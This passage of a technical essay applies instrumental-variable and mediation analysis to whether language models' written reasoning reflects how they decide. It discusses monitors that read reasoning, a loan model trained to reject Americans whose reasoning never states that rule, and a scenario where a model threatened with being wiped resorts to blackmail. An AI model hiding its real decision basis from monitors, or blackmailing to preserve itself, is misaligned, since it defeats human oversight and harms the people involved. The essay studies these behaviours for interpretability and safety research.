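A researcher who sees only a summary can therefore let M record whether the summary mentions the hint. This measure is weaker than one taken from the reasoning itself. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiments, models disclosed the misleading information in 81% to 98% of the available reasoning texts, but in only 7% to 90% of visible responses. A violation might then mean only that the summary left out something the reasoning had stated, though that is still useful to know for a user who never sees the reasoning.

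The inequalities also help when reasoning written for one prompt doesn't fit the other. Suppose the reasoning includes "the professor is probably right about C" and the experimenter places it after a prompt that mentions no professor. If the answer changes, the cause may be this mismatch, which would not occur in normal use. The inequalities avoid this problem because they use only reasoning that the model wrote for the prompt it was given.

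### One channel is not faithfulness

The direct effect can be small even when the reasoning conceals the real basis for a decision. For example, *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of loan decisions, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to approve Canadian applicants and reject Americans. On 2,000 new applications, the model followed this rule about 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. It described the same annual deficit of $1,090 as insignificant for a Canadian and as a sign of high risk for an otherwise identical American.

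The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, then changed the nationality in the prompt and kept the reasoning the same. About 85% of the recommendations didn't change. The researchers concluded that most of the effect passed through the reasoning, which was correct as a claim about mediation, but someone reading the reasoning would not have learned the rule the model was applying.

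The text in the published example ends by judging whether the applicant is likely to repay, which practically settles the recommendation. A model that had chosen its answer before writing could produce such a text as a rationalisation and then copy its conclusion, so the direct effect would be near zero. For the same reason, Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effects show that silent reasoning influenced the answer, but don't rule out that the model wrote it to support a decision it had already made.

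Cutting the text earlier makes the test more informative. When the researchers let the loan model add to its reasoning after they changed the nationality, the share of unchanged recommendations dropped from 85% to 75%. When they also deleted the second half of the reasoning, it dropped to about 37%. Much of the apparent mediation therefore depended on the later part of the text, although in these versions nationality could also affect the recommendation through the sentences the model added.

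One commenter on the post objected that the model had used its reasoning only as a convenient place to store a decision it had already made. The commenter expected that with longer or more varied training, the model would learn to rely on the nationality in the prompt and ignore the written reasoning. The experiment didn't test that prediction, but it is a reason not to assume that the direct effect will also be small in other models.

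Copying can also mislead an experimenter who changes the reasoning instead of the prompt. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces the reasoning of models that navigate physical spaces while keeping their instructions and camera images fixed. It acknowledges that a model might follow the words "turn right" in the inserted text without following the argument for doing so.

The prompt can have a direct effect on the answer even when the reasoning conceals nothing. Suppose a question mentions 47 boxes, and the reasoning uses 47 throughout but mistakenly says 74 in the last line. A model that checks the question and answers with 47 violates the exclusion restriction, because its answer depends on the prompt as well as the written reasoning. Yet the reasoning may accurately describe how the model solved the problem, and the check improved the answer.

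The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes the general argument in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. According to nostalgebraist, research on faithfulness often tests whether the answer depends only on the text, but readers want to know whether the text reflects the model's actual thinking. The first property isn't necessary for the second, because a model may work out an easy answer internally and then report it accurately in both the reasoning and the answer. It isn't sufficient either, because a text could contain an open argument for answer A and a hidden message that supports A for a different reason.

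nostalgebraist uses an imagined psychology experiment to show why the first property may not even be desirable. The experimenter asks which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of the subject's voice and makes the subject say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The subject regains control just before the last word of the answer. The subject could then say "French", which is true, or "Italian", which is consistent with the preceding sentences, but the usual test would count only "Italian" as faithful.

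This objection applies most clearly to experiments that force obvious falsehoods into the reasoning. It is weaker when the model wrote the reasoning itself and the prompt changes only in something that should be irrelevant, such as a suggested answer or an applicant's nationality, because the model then doesn't have to choose between truth and consistency.

Mediation also matters to people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning, however faithfulness is defined. They need to know whether something can influence a model's decision without passing through the text. The text can be very useful to them. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a monitor given guidance on what to look for caught 78% of corrupted decisions by reading one model's full reasoning, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Monitors that saw only visible responses caught at most 32%. But if a model can bypass its text,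 an unsuspicious text is weak evidence that nothing influenced the decision. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) therefore recommends causal tests before relying on reasoning as an explanation. It also reports that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat it as an interpretability technique.

How easily a model can bypass the text probably depends on the task. As nostalgebraist points out, in a long calculation whose steps depend on one another, the model has to write down intermediate results because it can do only a limited number of steps internally before producing the next token. The measurements in *Bypassing the Rationale* fit this. The reasoning had almost no influence on answers to questions about common misconceptions, and tended to have more on answers to arithmetic problems that required several steps. A rule such as "approve Canadians" needs no intermediate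 steps, so the model can apply it without writing it down, and a monitor can't rely on the difficulty of the task to expose it.

Whether a direct effect is harmless also depends on which part of the prompt causes it. It is harmless for a model to correct a misread number by going back to the question. In the loan experiment, however, changing only the applicant's nationality changed about 15% of recommendations, and a loan officer comparing the two files would have found the same reasoning in both.

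## Editing one step of the reasoning

An experimenter can also leave the prompt alone and change a single step of the reasoning. Suppose a shop has 6 boxes of 8 pens and gives 5 pens away, and the question is how many are left. The model writes "6 × 8 = 48", which would normally lead it to answer 43. The experimenter stops the model there and tosses a coin. On heads, the experimenter changes 48 to 58. The model then finishes its reasoning and answers. If it carries on with the altered number, it should answer 53.

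The edit is the instrument, Z. M is 1 if the rest of the reasoning uses 58 and 0 if it doesn't. Y records whether the answer is 53, the target answer. The exclusion restriction requires the edit to affect the answer only by getting the rest of the reasoning to use 58.

In some runs the model will not use the edit, just as some patients went without a flu shot although their physician had received a letter. The model may ignore the altered line and multiply again, or it may correct 6 × 8 to 48 and continue from there. Economists call this non-compliance. Runs in which the model would not use 58 whether or not the line is edited are never-adopting runs, which correspond to the never-takers. Monotonicity means that there are no runs in which the model would use 58 if the line were left alone but not if it were edited.

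The following numbers are an invented illustration, per 100 runs in each group.

| Answer and rest of reasoning | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| 43, doesn't use 58 | 96 | 28 |
| 53, doesn't use 58 | 2 | 12 |
| 43, uses 58 | 0 | 3 |
| 53, uses 58 | 2 | 57 |

Two unedited runs reach 53 without using 58, perhaps by adding the 5 pens instead of subtracting them. Under full mediation, the edit could only shrink this group, by getting runs to use 58, but the group grows from 2 to 12. Under monotonicity, the 40 edited runs that don't use 58 are all never-adopting runs, so the edit must have changed the answer in at least 10 of them, or 25%.

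Without assuming monotonicity, the conclusion is weaker but still holds. Pearl's sum for M = 0 is 0.96 + 0.12 = 1.08, which is 0.08 above the limit of 1. So in at least 8% of all runs, the edit changed the answer from 43 to 53 even though the rest of the reasoning would not have used 58 with or without the edit.

Such a run can happen without hidden reasoning. After the altered line, the model might write "now subtract the pens given away" and answer 53 without repeating 58. It would have taken 58 directly from the altered line, which is also part of the written reasoning. The violation therefore rules out only the narrower claim that an error must spread through the later steps to affect the answer.

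### The ratio estimate

Economists usually then estimate the mediator's effect on the outcome by dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the mediator. In Imbens's analysis of the flu trial, the letter lowered hospital admissions by 1.5 percentage points and raised vaccination by 11.9, which gives a ratio of about −0.125. If all the assumptions hold, the vaccine reduced admissions among compliers by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 9 points. Hirano and colleagues' figure of 8.2 points came from a more complex model of the same trial.

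For edits, the ratio separates how often the later reasoning adopts the edited value from how often the answer changes when it does. Suppose an edit changes 20% of the answers on each of two tasks, so a study that reported only changed answers would give both the same score. On the first task, the later reasoning adopts the edited value in 25% of runs, so the ratio is 0.8 and the answer usually changes when the reasoning does. On the second, the later reasoning adopts it in 80% of runs, so the ratio is 0.25 and the answer usually stays the same even when the reasoning changes.

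In the example with the pens, the edit raises the share of target answers from 4% to 69% and the share of runs that use the number 58 from 2% to 60%. The ratio of the two increases is 0.65/0.58, or 1.12. If the assumptions hold, this ratio is an average change in a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Under full mediation, the edit can change the answer only in moved runs, and 58 moved runs per 100 cannot produce 65 additional target answers. Imbens describes this check for any yes/no outcome.

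Defiers, runs that would use 58 without the edit but not with it, can't explain the excess either. Only 2% of unedited runs use 58, so at most 2% of runs could be defiers. In that case, 60% of runs would move in the intended direction, and the edit could change at most 62% of answers.

A ratio below 1 is much weaker evidence. Suppose 10 of the 57 edited runs that used 58 and answered 53 had answered 43 instead. The number of runs that answered 53 without using 58 would still have risen from 2 to 12, so the inequalities would still reject full mediation, even though the ratio would fall to 0.55/0.58, or 0.95, which looks like strong support for the channel. The flu data contain a small violation of this kind. The share of patients who had the shot and were still hospitalized should not have been lower among those whose physician got a letter, but it was 2.11% in that group and 2.16% among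 the others. The difference is not statistically significant.

The ratio also becomes unreliable when few runs adopt the edit. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied an AI agent that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. When they edited only the statements about a file's lock in the agent's finished reasoning, the agent changed its decision about moving the file in only one case. But when they replaced the whole reasoning with reasoning written for an unlocked file, the model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it had its own reasoning.

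The small effect of the edit is therefore no evidence that the reasoning was unimportant. The text was already complete, so no later sentence could adopt the new lock value, and the plan at the end still followed from the old one. The edit had zero effect on M, so the ratio of its effect on the answer to its effect on M is undefined. When the effect on M is close to zero, the ratio is unreliable. If an edit raises adoption by 3 points and target answers by 3 points, the ratio is 1, but a chance error of up to 2 points in the answers could put it anywhere between 0.33 and 1.67.

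### Inserting mistakes

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. The researchers sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, averaging about four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice collections. Another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant then wrote the remaining sentences again. The researchers checked how often the assistant's answer differed from the original.

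In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After an edit changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly carried the mistake forward and calculated 6%. No option matched that result, so this question has no target answer. The model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues report that in such cases the model often picks the option closest to its result, and they cite this example, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.

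The table gives results for five of the eight collections. A score of 0 means the mistakes never changed the answer, and higher scores mean they changed it more often.

| Collection | Score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
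| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Mistakes in the reasoning changed the answer most often on the two collections where the model did worst without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its written reasoning when it can't find the answer otherwise. But reasoning can affect answers without improving them. It raised accuracy by only 1 point on LogiQA and lowered it by almost 5 points on HellaSwag, yet mistakes changed the answer more often on both than on MMLU.

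Lanham and colleagues read a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is certain. A model that noticed the mistake and corrected it in the next sentence would also score low, even if its answer depended entirely on the text. Recording M would distinguish these cases. The score has two other sources of error. The rewriting model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have contained one. Some answers would also have changed without any mistake, because the assistant sampled the remaining sentences again.

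### Where the text states the answer

Other experimenters corrupt part of a finished solution and give the whole text to a model. Worked solutions to the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24". According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), this line can account for most of what such an experiment measures.

Garcia divided each solution into thirds and replaced the steps in one third with wrong ones. For Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, errors in the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, but errors in the last third reduced it from 97% to 21%. Most of this drop seems to have come from changing the stated answer rather than the calculations near the end. When Garcia removed the statement of the answer but kept all the reasoning before it, errors in the last third reduced accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4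 points instead of 76.

The exact size of the 19-fold reduction is uncertain, because the remaining 4 points are the net result of 18 answers that became wrong and 6 that became right, out of 300. Garcia reports a p-value of 0.022 alongside the reduction, but that value is for a test of whether the remaining 4 points differ from zero. The difference between 76 and 4 points is far larger than chance could plausibly explain.

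In a further experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

When the answer line was correct, wrong reasoning lowered accuracy by only 5 points. Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. This is mostly right, but the reasoning mattered considerably when the answer line was wrong. Accuracy was then 40% with correct reasoning and 2% without it.

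Suppose M records whether the intermediate calculation contains the error. If the edit also changes the answer line, the model can copy the new answer from that line. This gives Z a second route to Y, so the exclusion restriction fails. Lanham and colleagues avoided editing the answer line by letting the model write its own ending after the mistake. But such an ending usually includes an answer too, as in their TV example, so a ratio close to 1 may mean only that the model copies its own last line.

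Some models follow the last line much more often than others. Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases, and in every case when the last line was worded more forcefully. The larger Qwen 2.5-32B followed it in only 1%, so the problem may be minor in the much larger leading models of 2026. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a line before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in only 2% of cases.

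These experiments concern how a model uses a finished text, but intermediate steps can matter a great deal while the model is still writing. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B at different points in its own reasoning and asked for an answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end. Garcia recommends that anyone who corrupts reasoning first check that the model does better with the reasoning than with the question alone, report where the text states the answer, and test each part of the text separately.

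### Harmless edits as a control

Every edit changes the wording of a text along with its content. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call this a compound treatment in *Compared to What?* and show how it can mislead researchers who edit prompts. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. The model also changed its answer in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the 14.9% doesn't by itself show gender bias.

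Similar rates don't prove that gender has no effect, because paraphrases might change the answers in all directions while a change of gender might shift them consistently in one. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate the direction of the change where they can. With this method they found clear gender bias in a task where models infer people's occupations from short biographies, so the control doesn't remove every effect.

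For written reasoning, the equivalent is a placebo edit that rewords the line but keeps its meaning, such as "6 boxes of 8 make 48". Yang and colleagues match the share of tokens each edit changes, usually to within half a percentage point, because they expect larger edits to cause more change. The violation in the pens example would disappear if the reworded line also led the model to answer 53 twelve times without using 58, for instance because the model detects that it didn't write the line.

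Harmless edits are hard to identify in advance. In one version of the experiment, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put the wrong sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A blander replacement raised its accuracy from 6% to 27%, still well below the 61% it achieved with the original line.

Unlike a placebo, a second wrong value can reproduce the model's reaction to a wrong value. The experimenter could change 48 to 58 in half of the runs and to 68 in the other half. Both numbers contradict the question, but only 58 leads to the answer 53. Comparing how often the model answers 53 in the two halves would largely remove the effect of any confusion that a wrong number might cause.

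### Edits with a known target

This comparison is possible only if the experimenter knows which answer should follow from each edit. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses a task designed to guarantee this. The prompt lists facts about invented names, each of the form "The r of X is Y". The model has to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down every name it reaches. If the experimenters replace one of these names, the list determines a new final answer, so they can tell whether the model's answer follows from the edit or has changed in some other way.

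Qwen3-4B gave the target answer after 88.2% of these text edits. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then tried to change the same step without changing the words. They recorded the model's activations in a run where it wrote the other name, and substituted them at the corresponding place in the original run. This technique, activation patching, produced the target answer in 76.9% of cases. Patching a random position produced it in about 11%. When they patched in a name from a different problem, the model gave that name as its answer in at most 15% of cases, so it wasn't simply repeating whatever they inserted.

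Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often a stated step affects the answer, since the model may reread its text and react to the visible inconsistency. But activation patching may understate it, because the original word remains in the text and the layers before the patch have already processed it. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed to the target only 83% of the time, less often than with text editing. The true figure may lie between the two estimates.

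The gap between the methods was 20 points for chains of two facts and 7 points for chains of six. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps as the chains grew longer. Patching a step produced the target answer in 68% of cases for chains of two facts and in 30% for chains of six.

This task would suit the inequalities well. The next name the model writes after an edit shows whether it has adopted the new value, so M would be easy to record. Editing the last name in the chain wouldn't work, because there would be no later step before the answer where the model could adopt the new value.

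### Keeping only runs that were right

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly and in the required format. This left 224 of 250 runs for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B. Such a rule is convenient, since it is often unclear what an edit should do to reasoning that was already wrong. But it can bias the result. *Correctness Conditioning* gives an exact formula for the bias. Let C be 1 if the original answer was correct, and let A be 1 if the model gives the answer that follows from the edit. The share of edits followed is E[AC]/E[C] among the correct runs and E[A] among all runs. The difference is

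E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C=1).

Leaving out the questions a model originally got wrong raises its score if the model follows edits less often on those questions. GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 arithmetic tasks correctly. It followed 58.1% of the edits on the tasks it got right but only 50.7% overall, a gap of 7.4 points, which implies that it followed about 43% of the edits on the tasks it got wrong. Three other models had gaps between 1.6 and 6.0 points, two of which were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the gap arises because models are more likely to answer easier tasks correctly.

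The size of the gap may not carry over to edits of a model's own reasoning. The study presented each edited calculation as a separate task instead of inserting the edit into text the model had written. A model that can solve the original task can often solve the altered one too, and this alone would make A and C rise together. The formula is simple algebra and applies to any experiment.

Selection can also create a false violation of the inequalities. Suppose a researcher uses the original runs as the unedited group and keeps only those that answered 43, which excludes any that answered 53. If 2% of runs would add the pens instead of subtracting them, with or without the edit, some edited runs will still answer 53 without using 58. The test would then tend to reject full mediation even if it were true.

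The remedy is to have the model write a new continuation from the same line in both groups. The researcher can still select questions or beginnings by whether the original answer was correct, because that happens before the coin toss. This selection limits which runs the result applies to but doesn't bias the comparison between the groups.

### An "instrumental signal"

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a method for evaluating written reasoning, borrows the language of instrumental variables and calls its edits an "instrumental signal". It aims to use a model to assess reasoning while avoiding the model's tendency to approve of its own work. It defines faithfulness by the text alone, requiring each step to be correct and to follow from the steps before it.

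FACT-E cuts the reasoning after one of its steps and has the model write a second continuation that contains a deliberate error, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. The model then picks the better continuation. In one example, the original continuation correctly gives the length of a triangle's side as √51, while the altered one wrongly treats that side as the hypotenuse and gives 10. The faithfulness score is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the original. FACT-E multiplies it by a second score for the model's confidence that the reasoning leads to the correct answer.

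In FACT-E, the injected error serves as the instrument and the model's judgement of the text is the outcome, so the method estimates how much an error affects that judgement. It doesn't divide this effect by the error's effect on a mediator, so it gives no ratio estimate. The closest equivalent in the flu trial is the comparison of hospital visits with and without the letter.

FACT-E also assumes the exclusion restriction instead of testing it. In Sun and colleagues' causal graph, an unobserved bias affects the text, the model's evaluation and the final score, and the injected error affects the score only through the evaluation. Their graph of how a model answers a question has arrows from the question to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer, but no direct arrow from the question to the answer, so it assumes full mediation. No result of the scoring procedure could contradict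 either assumption.

Sun and colleagues argue that the bias cancels out because the same model writes both continuations from the same beginning. But the model writes one freely and is told to include an error in the other. If the second reads less naturally, the model may prefer the original without checking the logic. Comparing the original with a harmless rewrite would help show how strong this preference is. The score also depends on how obvious the injected errors are, since the model can still prefer flawed reasoning to a worse alternative.

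FACT-E's score can help choose the correct solution from several attempts at a problem. On the competition problems of MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time when FACT-E chose the reasoning, compared with 78.7% for ordinary chain of thought and 82.8% for a method that combines several sampled answers. The score doesn't measure whether the model's answers depend on its reasoning, because FACT-E compares the model's assessments of two texts and never checks whether its answer changes when a step is edited.

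## Reasoning the model did not write itself

A handwritten step can change a model's answer through its content, but also because the model was unlikely to write it at that point. Researchers call text on-policy if the model sampled it in that context and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy text may lead a model to recheck its work or abandon a line of argument. The edit then has a second route to the answer, so the exclusion restriction fails even if the new content is exactly what the experimenter intended.

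Models respond differently to text they didn't write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gave five chat models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the others. Each model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy on its own text, meaning it was most certain there. In a comparison across sizes, the difference in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) for those with about 70 billion.

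A model's own words can also be off-policy when they are moved to a different prompt. G. and Lindsey took the opening "Haggis is" from Llama-3.1-70B's description of haggis and placed it after a request to think of any food. The model's later predictions were less certain than after the original request, and the same happened with seven other topics. The rule that identical tokens have identical effects still holds, because it applies only when the prompt is also the same.

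### Detecting an insertion and reverting to the usual answer

A model's predictions can become less certain without its answer changing, so Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured answers directly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless questions of taste, such as "Tea or coffee?", to avoid mistaking the model's moral objection for a reaction to tampering. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model always chose the same option. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, this left 652 of 1,527 questions.

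Wang and colleagues then inserted some reasoning that favoured the other option and broke off mid-sentence. The model continued the reasoning and answered. They counted a reversion if the final answer moved away from the option the inserted text favoured. In a separate follow-up question, they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text.

Opus 4.5 had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on tampered and untampered runs. Guessing would give 50%. It raised no false alarms, so it must have detected about 35% of the insertions. It reverted in 48.6% of runs, and in 25% of runs it reverted without detecting anything. The other shares in the table follow from Wang and colleagues' figures.

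| | Reverted | Did not revert |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the insertion | 24% | 11% |
| Did not detect it | 25% | 40% |

An experimenter who discarded every run in which the model reported tampering would therefore miss about half of the reversions. The model reverted in about 68% of the runs where it detected the insertion and about 38% of the runs where it didn't. This difference doesn't show that suspicion caused the reversion, because the question about tampering came after the answer. In one case, the reversion led to the detection. Opus explained that its reasoning had favoured saltwater while its answer was freshwater, so it concluded that the reasoning was not its own.

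The detection rate also depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues could not edit Opus's hidden reasoning, so they typed a reasoning tag into the visible reply. When they let the model explain its verdicts, 97% of its explanations for the reasoning insertions it detected cited an odd structure, mostly this tag.

Opus reverted mostly in response to the content of the inserted text. It was far more likely to move away from text that opposed its usual preference than from text that supported it. When other models reworded the insertions without changing the position they took, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold but reversion did not clearly change, so a foreign style alone had little effect on the answer for these questions. Suspicion can still affect the answer when something prompts it. A warning that some of the text might be inserted raised reversion by 17 to 45 percentage points,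 although it also told the model to resist such text.

A reversion can break the exclusion restriction without violating the inequalities. In one run, the inserted reasoning favoured knitting a scarf over folding origami. Opus finished the sentence in favour of knitting, then chose origami. Suppose M records which option the reasoning favours, and Opus would have chosen knitting if it had reached the same conclusion in its own words. Then the insertion affected the answer by a route other than M. But the inequalities cannot detect direct effects in runs where the insertion changed M, as it did here.

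Foreign text distorts the ratio estimate instead. Suppose an insertion leads the reasoning to favour the target option in 60 of 100 runs, but the model chooses that option in only 40 of those 60 because the text is foreign. If, without the insertion, the reasoning never favours the target and the model never chooses it, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. With text in the model's own style, it might have been 1.

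Off-policy text can also make reasoning look more important than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but much of this change came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the models towards the decisions they make without reasoning. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved decisions back, which suggests that the content itself has a modest effect.

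Asking models about tampering is a poor way to rule out such disturbances. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Even after a warning, the models mostly detected changes at rates close to chance, and they were no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. These results don't show that the edits had no effect, because a model does not have to detect an edit to respond to it.

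A model's failure to mention an edit to its text is no evidence that the edit had no effect on it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was writing. Fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned the substitution, yet all 19 models became less certain about the words that followed. Much of this added uncertainty may be due to the nonsense that the swaps produced, since most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word.

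Experiments by G. and Lindsey suggest why the two measures differ. When the researchers replaced some of Llama's stored activations for the prompt, Llama reversed its verdict on whether its reply had been inserted. The part of the activation change along the model's internal measures of surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict. The model's report and its change in confidence therefore seem to depend on different internal processes.

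### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

An obvious remedy is to let the model write the edit. Macar and colleagues compared this with other methods in a scenario where the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some runs end in blackmail, and in a related scenario some end in whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggested alternatives.

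The researchers wrote some sentences by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning in different runs. For resampled sentences, they stopped the model at a chosen point, had it write a batch of possible next sentences, and kept those with the intended meaning. They judged meaning by sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries that are similar for sentences with similar meanings.

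Handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before and after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan.

| Scenario and reaction | Resampled | Handwritten | Same model, other run | Another model |
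|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: ignored | 11.4% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 21.1% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 67.4% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Whistleblowing: ignored | 7.1% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 5.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 87.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.5% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than the others. In the blackmail scenario, however, they changed its immediate plan only slightly more often, so most of the difference in final behaviour must have arisen later. Macar and colleagues suggest that models correct or overwrite sentences that don't fit the context.

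The resampled sentences may also have been more relevant than the handwritten ones. After the model speculated that the executive's lover might have his passcode, one resampled objection to that idea was "However, that's speculative." A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this," which could appear almost anywhere. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of authorship with the effect of relevance. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities choose sentences. These still had smaller effects than the resampled ones, so likelihood alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

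Some of the small effects could be due to redundancy in the reasoning, even if the model does not react to text it did not write. According to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), removing, paraphrasing or replacing a single step usually makes no difference, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. The advantage of resampling may depend on the task. On mathematics problems, 32% of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9% of handwritten ones.

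### Resampling as an instrument

Once the text up to some point is fixed, only the sampler's random numbers determine the next sentence, and those numbers are independent of the earlier text. Comparing the answers that follow different draws is therefore a randomised experiment that uses only sentences the model wrote itself. For any two sentences the model might write at that point, the comparison gives the total effect on the answer of writing one instead of the other.

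The comparison must start from the same text, because pooling different starting points creates the same confounding as pooling easy and hard questions.

Selecting sentences by meaning introduces a different problem. Let a be 1 if the sentence expresses doubt and 0 if it doesn't, let b stand for everything else about the sentence, and let μ(a,b) be the share of runs that end in blackmail after such a sentence. The difference between doubtful and other draws is

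E[Y | a=1] − E[Y | a=0] = Σ_b P(b | a=1) [μ(1,b) − μ(0,b)] + Σ_b μ(0,b) [P(b | a=1) − P(b | a=0)].

The first sum is the effect of doubt with the rest of the sentence held fixed. The second arises because doubtful sentences tend to differ from other sentences in more than their doubt.

Suppose 80% of sentences that express doubt also suggest writing to the board, compared with 20% of other sentences. The model resorts to blackmail in 20% of runs with this suggestion and 50% of runs without it, whether or not the sentence expresses doubt. The blackmail rate is then 26% after sentences that express doubt and 44% after the others. The randomised comparison therefore shows an 18-point difference even though doubt itself has no effect.

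*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the isolated effect of an attribute, which is the effect of that attribute alone, from its natural effect, which includes the effects of attributes that usually accompany it. To estimate the isolated effect, a researcher needs sentences with and without the attribute for every version of the remaining text. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a simple case in which this is possible. Changing "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" changes the pronoun but not the profession, even if the two are correlated in the collection. Doubt is harder to isolate because a sentence that questions a plan usually also has to mention the plan.

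Resampling therefore gives valid estimates of the effect of a particular sentence and of the natural effect of a meaning, but not of the isolated effect of that meaning. It also doesn't justify a ratio estimate for a later mediator, such as whether the subsequent reasoning contains a plan to make a threat, because the sentence might affect the answer without changing that mediator. For instance, the sentence might suggest a different recipient for the email or, near the end of the reasoning, state the answer.

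Even a sentence sampled from the model can bring back part of the original problem if its meaning is rare. If only one draw in 500 expresses an ethical concern, that draw is the model's own writing but still unlikely in that context. When G. and Lindsey appended tokens to which the model had assigned lower probability, its next predictions tended to become less certain. Experimenters should therefore record the probability of each selected sentence.

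Selecting runs by their later text is riskier still. Models often repeat an idea after an experimenter has removed it, so Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly and, for one measure, use only runs in which the idea never returns. By this measure, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on blackmail. But whether an idea returns depends on what happens after the draw. Runs in which it doesn't return may differ in other ways, such as having already turned towards a peaceful plan, so the comparison is no longer fully randomised.

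### Comparing untouched, paraphrased and resampled sentences

An experiment can separate some of these effects by assigning runs to three groups. The experimenter first chooses where to stop the model, then fixes the text up to that point and assigns each run at random:

- In the untouched group, the original next sentence stays.
- In the paraphrase group, a reworded version with the same meaning replaces it.
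- In the resampled group, the model writes a new sentence, and the experimenter keeps every draw and labels its meaning.

In all three groups, the model then writes the rest of the reasoning and the answer afresh. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Runs ending in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 60% |
| Paraphrase | 52% |
| Resampled, all draws | 45% |
| Resampled, expresses doubt (one draw in five) | 25% |
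| Resampled, no doubt | 50% |

Replacing the original sentence with doubtful ones lowers the blackmail rate by 35 points, but replacing it with sentences without doubt also lowers the rate, by 10 points. The natural effect of doubt is the remaining 25 points. Without the second comparison, an experimenter would attribute all 35 points to doubt. The 10-point drop is likely if the experimenter chose the original run because it ended in blackmail, since its sentences will tend to favour that outcome more than average. In the paraphrase group, rewording alone lowers the rate by 8 points, so a handwritten doubtful sentence that lowered it by 10 would be weak evidence that doubt mattered.

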